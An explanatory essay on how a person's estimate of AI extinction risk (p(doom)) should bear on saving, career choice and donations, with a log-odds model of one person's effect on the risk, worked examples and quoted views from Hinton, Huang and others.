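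Continuing to save is consistent with a fairly high p(doom). A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1.05% a year if the danger is spread evenly. For someone whose pension grows by 5% a year, this lowers the expected growth to:

1.05 × (1 − 0.0105) − 1 ≈ 3.9% a year

She should still save, because the chance of extinction within the decade would have to be about 39% to cancel the whole 5%. Her other expectations about AI also matter, since she has less need to save if she thinks AI will make everyone rich and more if she thinks it will take her job.

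Research on job worries can't stand in for research on p(doom), because people who fear unemployment have a reason to save more, while expecting extinction is a reason to save less. *Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, examines whether workers in Luxembourg who feel threatened by new technology save more as a precaution. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* addresses a similar question about Americans' expected saving.

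No published study appears to have followed people to see whether those with a higher p(doom) later change careers or donate more. Safety researchers are more worried than other AI researchers, but they may have taken the job because they were worried or become worried after taking it. In a good study, researchers would need to ask people both how high they think the risk is and how much they think they could lower it. Then, if worried people donated no more than others, the researchers could tell whether they had ignored their beliefs or thought donations wouldn't help.

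Some evidence suggests that feeling they have a role to play affects how people respond to danger. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults about the end of the world (described in PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*), then had them read about a global risk, such as an economic or environmental one. Billet told DW that people who think their own actions matter, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. However, this evidence comes from survey answers, and people who tolerate a threat don't necessarily act to reduce it.

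Some people respond to fear in ways that don't reduce the risk. Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues had looked at rural property. A house in the country might help its owner survive a cyberattack on the power grid, but it wouldn't protect anyone from human extinction, and buying one makes neither event less likely.

### Reasons to say a higher or lower number

AI companies might benefit from frightening people. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching public listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. A warning that AI could kill everyone also implies the product is very powerful. Others suspect the biggest companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors.

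Financial self-interest is a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would probably fall in value if governments adopted the temporary ban he suggests. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong, and it isn't evidence that executives who still hold their shares are sincere.

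Money can also push estimates down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, has put the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at 0%. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton says that people like Huang have a large financial interest in not slowing down. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), Huang said of Hinton's own figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." That is fair, but a figure of exactly zero is a much stronger claim with no better scientific basis.

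People may also adjust what they say to avoid seeming odd. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, public estimates from the companies understate what these people believe. The wish to fit in could also raise estimates, since a person who says 0.1% would seem odd in a group where everyone else says 20%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This could be because better information makes people worry more, or because the company promotes people who share its founders' concerns.

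Someone who has built a career on preventing a disaster will find it painful to conclude that the disaster was never likely, and someone who has spent years building AI will find the opposite conclusion painful. In a CNN article that Scripps News carried, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin suggests a subtler influence. He thinks programmers find it seductive to make a machine come to life, and that this leads them to expect limitless progress.

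Hinton told the Guardian that he gave his figure of 10% to 20% to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to predict anything. He would have made the same point with 5% or 30%. A number chosen for emphasis shouldn't be used in a calculation as if it were a careful measurement.

These motives make it unwise to rely on the exact number, though none of them shows that any particular estimate is wrong. It therefore helps to know how much a decision about effort depends on that number.

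### How p(doom) enters the calculation

A person's p(doom) caps their personal risk reduction, but below that cap its effect depends on how work changes the risk. One possibility is that a given amount of work always shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of catastrophe. If work lowers the log-odds by a small amount d, the probability falls by approximately:

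fall in probability = d × p × (1 − p)

Suppose someone's career lowers the log-odds of doom by 0.0001, which reduces the odds by about one part in 10,000. At a p(doom) of 50%, the probability falls by 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000025, or 25 microdooms. At 5% it falls by about 5 microdooms, and at 99% by about 1.

One more person's work has the largest effect when the probability of catastrophe is near 50%, for the same reason that a vote matters most in a close election. At 1% there is little risk left to remove, and at 99% the problem is so hard that one more person is very unlikely to be what prevents a catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% would calculate the same effect as someone whose p(doom) is 95%.

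Assumptions other than the log-odds one are also reasonable. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. In that case, making one of them slightly less likely removes a fixed share of the risk. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If they are right, making one of those things slightly more likely raises the chance of survival by a fixed share. The table shows the effect in microdooms when each share is 0.01%.

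| p(doom) | Log-odds fall by 0.0001 | Removes 0.01% of the risk | Adds 0.01% to the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 1 |

A higher p(doom) is always a stronger reason to act under the second assumption and always a weaker one under the third. The log-odds version gives nearly the same results as the second assumption when p(doom) is low and as the third when it is high.

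### Two people with different numbers

Ines has a p(doom) of 50% and starts from the 25 microdooms in the table. That figure assumes that her work will help, that the field isn't too crowded, and that she will be as good at it as the average researcher. She then corrects it with some more guesses, all invented here:

| What Ines considers | Her guess | Microdooms left |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | There is a 50% chance that no work of this kind can help | 12.5 |
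| Crowding | Twice as many people do it as she assumed, which halves her effect | 6.25 |
| Skill | She will be 80% as productive as the average researcher | 5 |
| Chance of doing harm | There is a 60% chance that she lowers the risk and a 40% chance that she raises it by as much | 1 |

Together, the four corrections divide her effect by 25. Lowering her p(doom) from 50% to 5% would have divided it by about 5.

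Jonas thinks p(doom) is only 2%, but he expects to lower it by 50 microdooms. If we count only people now alive, Ines would save 8,000 lives on average and Jonas would save 400,000. He has a much stronger reason to do the work, although his p(doom) is a twenty-fifth of hers.

Jonas's estimate needs more justification than hers. Fifty microdooms is 0.25% of the total risk he estimates, so 400 people with the same effect would eliminate it. That would be a strange belief for an ordinary new recruit, but it is more plausible for an official about to write a large country's safety rules, or for someone with a rare skill that a small team urgently needs. The example shows that the person with the lower p(doom) can have more reason to act, but people like Jonas may be uncommon.

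Both also have to consider what they would give up. Even Ines's career looks better than donations like the ones Farah considered, which would save 100 lives, but it may not look better than another career she could have, and she may want a higher salary. Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned. His belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't settle whether that was worthwhile, because the answer depends on what his resignation changed.

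### How firm a credence has to be

Hinton openly admits that little supports his estimate. Two days after Coxon resigned, news sites were quoting a BBC interview in which Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. Readers may reasonably ask whether anyone should give up a career or a large sum of money because of a number like this.

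How much a stated probability should guide effort depends on whether the decision would change within the range that seems reasonable. Suppose Ines knows only that p(doom) is between 1% and 50%. With the log-odds assumption and the same four corrections, her effect is between 0.04 and 1 microdoom, or 320 to 8,000 lives on average. Even 320 is more than the 100 lives she would save by donating, so if those are her only two options, she can choose without deciding which p(doom) is right.

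She needs to be much surer that her work would help at all. If she raised her estimate of the chance that it would do harm from 40% to 51%, her expected effect would be negative, and a higher p(doom) wouldn't make it positive. A month spent finding out what happened to similar research in the past would probably help her more than a month refining her p(doom).

Some steps do require a firm p(doom), because they make sense only if catastrophe is likely. For example, someone who spends her retirement savings before 2030 because she guessed 50%, when a better estimate would have been 5%, has made a serious mistake that she can't undo. Training for a new field is safer, since the skills will usually be worth something even if the danger turns out to be small.

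Waiting for better evidence also uses up time to act, and the share it uses depends on when the danger is due. A year's delay takes up a fortieth of a 40-year career, but a tenth of the time available if the dangerous period ends in ten years. Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". If they are right, a year's delay would use up at least half of that time. The people with the most alarming forecasts therefore have the strongest case for acting before they can check them, which is a good reason to prefer steps that would still look sensible if the date passed and nothing happened.

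Governments face a similar problem on a larger scale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that extinction forecasts aren't falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks legislation needs a chain of physical evidence showing how the harm would happen. Soares replies that a superintelligent system would find methods people can't imagine, so the details don't matter. If that is true, nobody can supply the evidence Xing asks for, and Xing's standard would rule out acting against the danger even if it were real. But the same reply would protect any forecast from criticism, including a mistaken one.

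Part of the disagreement is about what caution means. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that a cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge to carry ten times as much. Xing's demand for evidence is the forecaster's kind of caution, and Hinton's warning is the engineer's. Hinton stresses that humanity would get no second chance after an AI takeover, whereas a government can usually end a pause that proves unnecessary. That gives governments a reason to accept weaker evidence for a pause than for most other restrictions of the same size. It helps Ines less, because her decision still depends on what she in particular would add.
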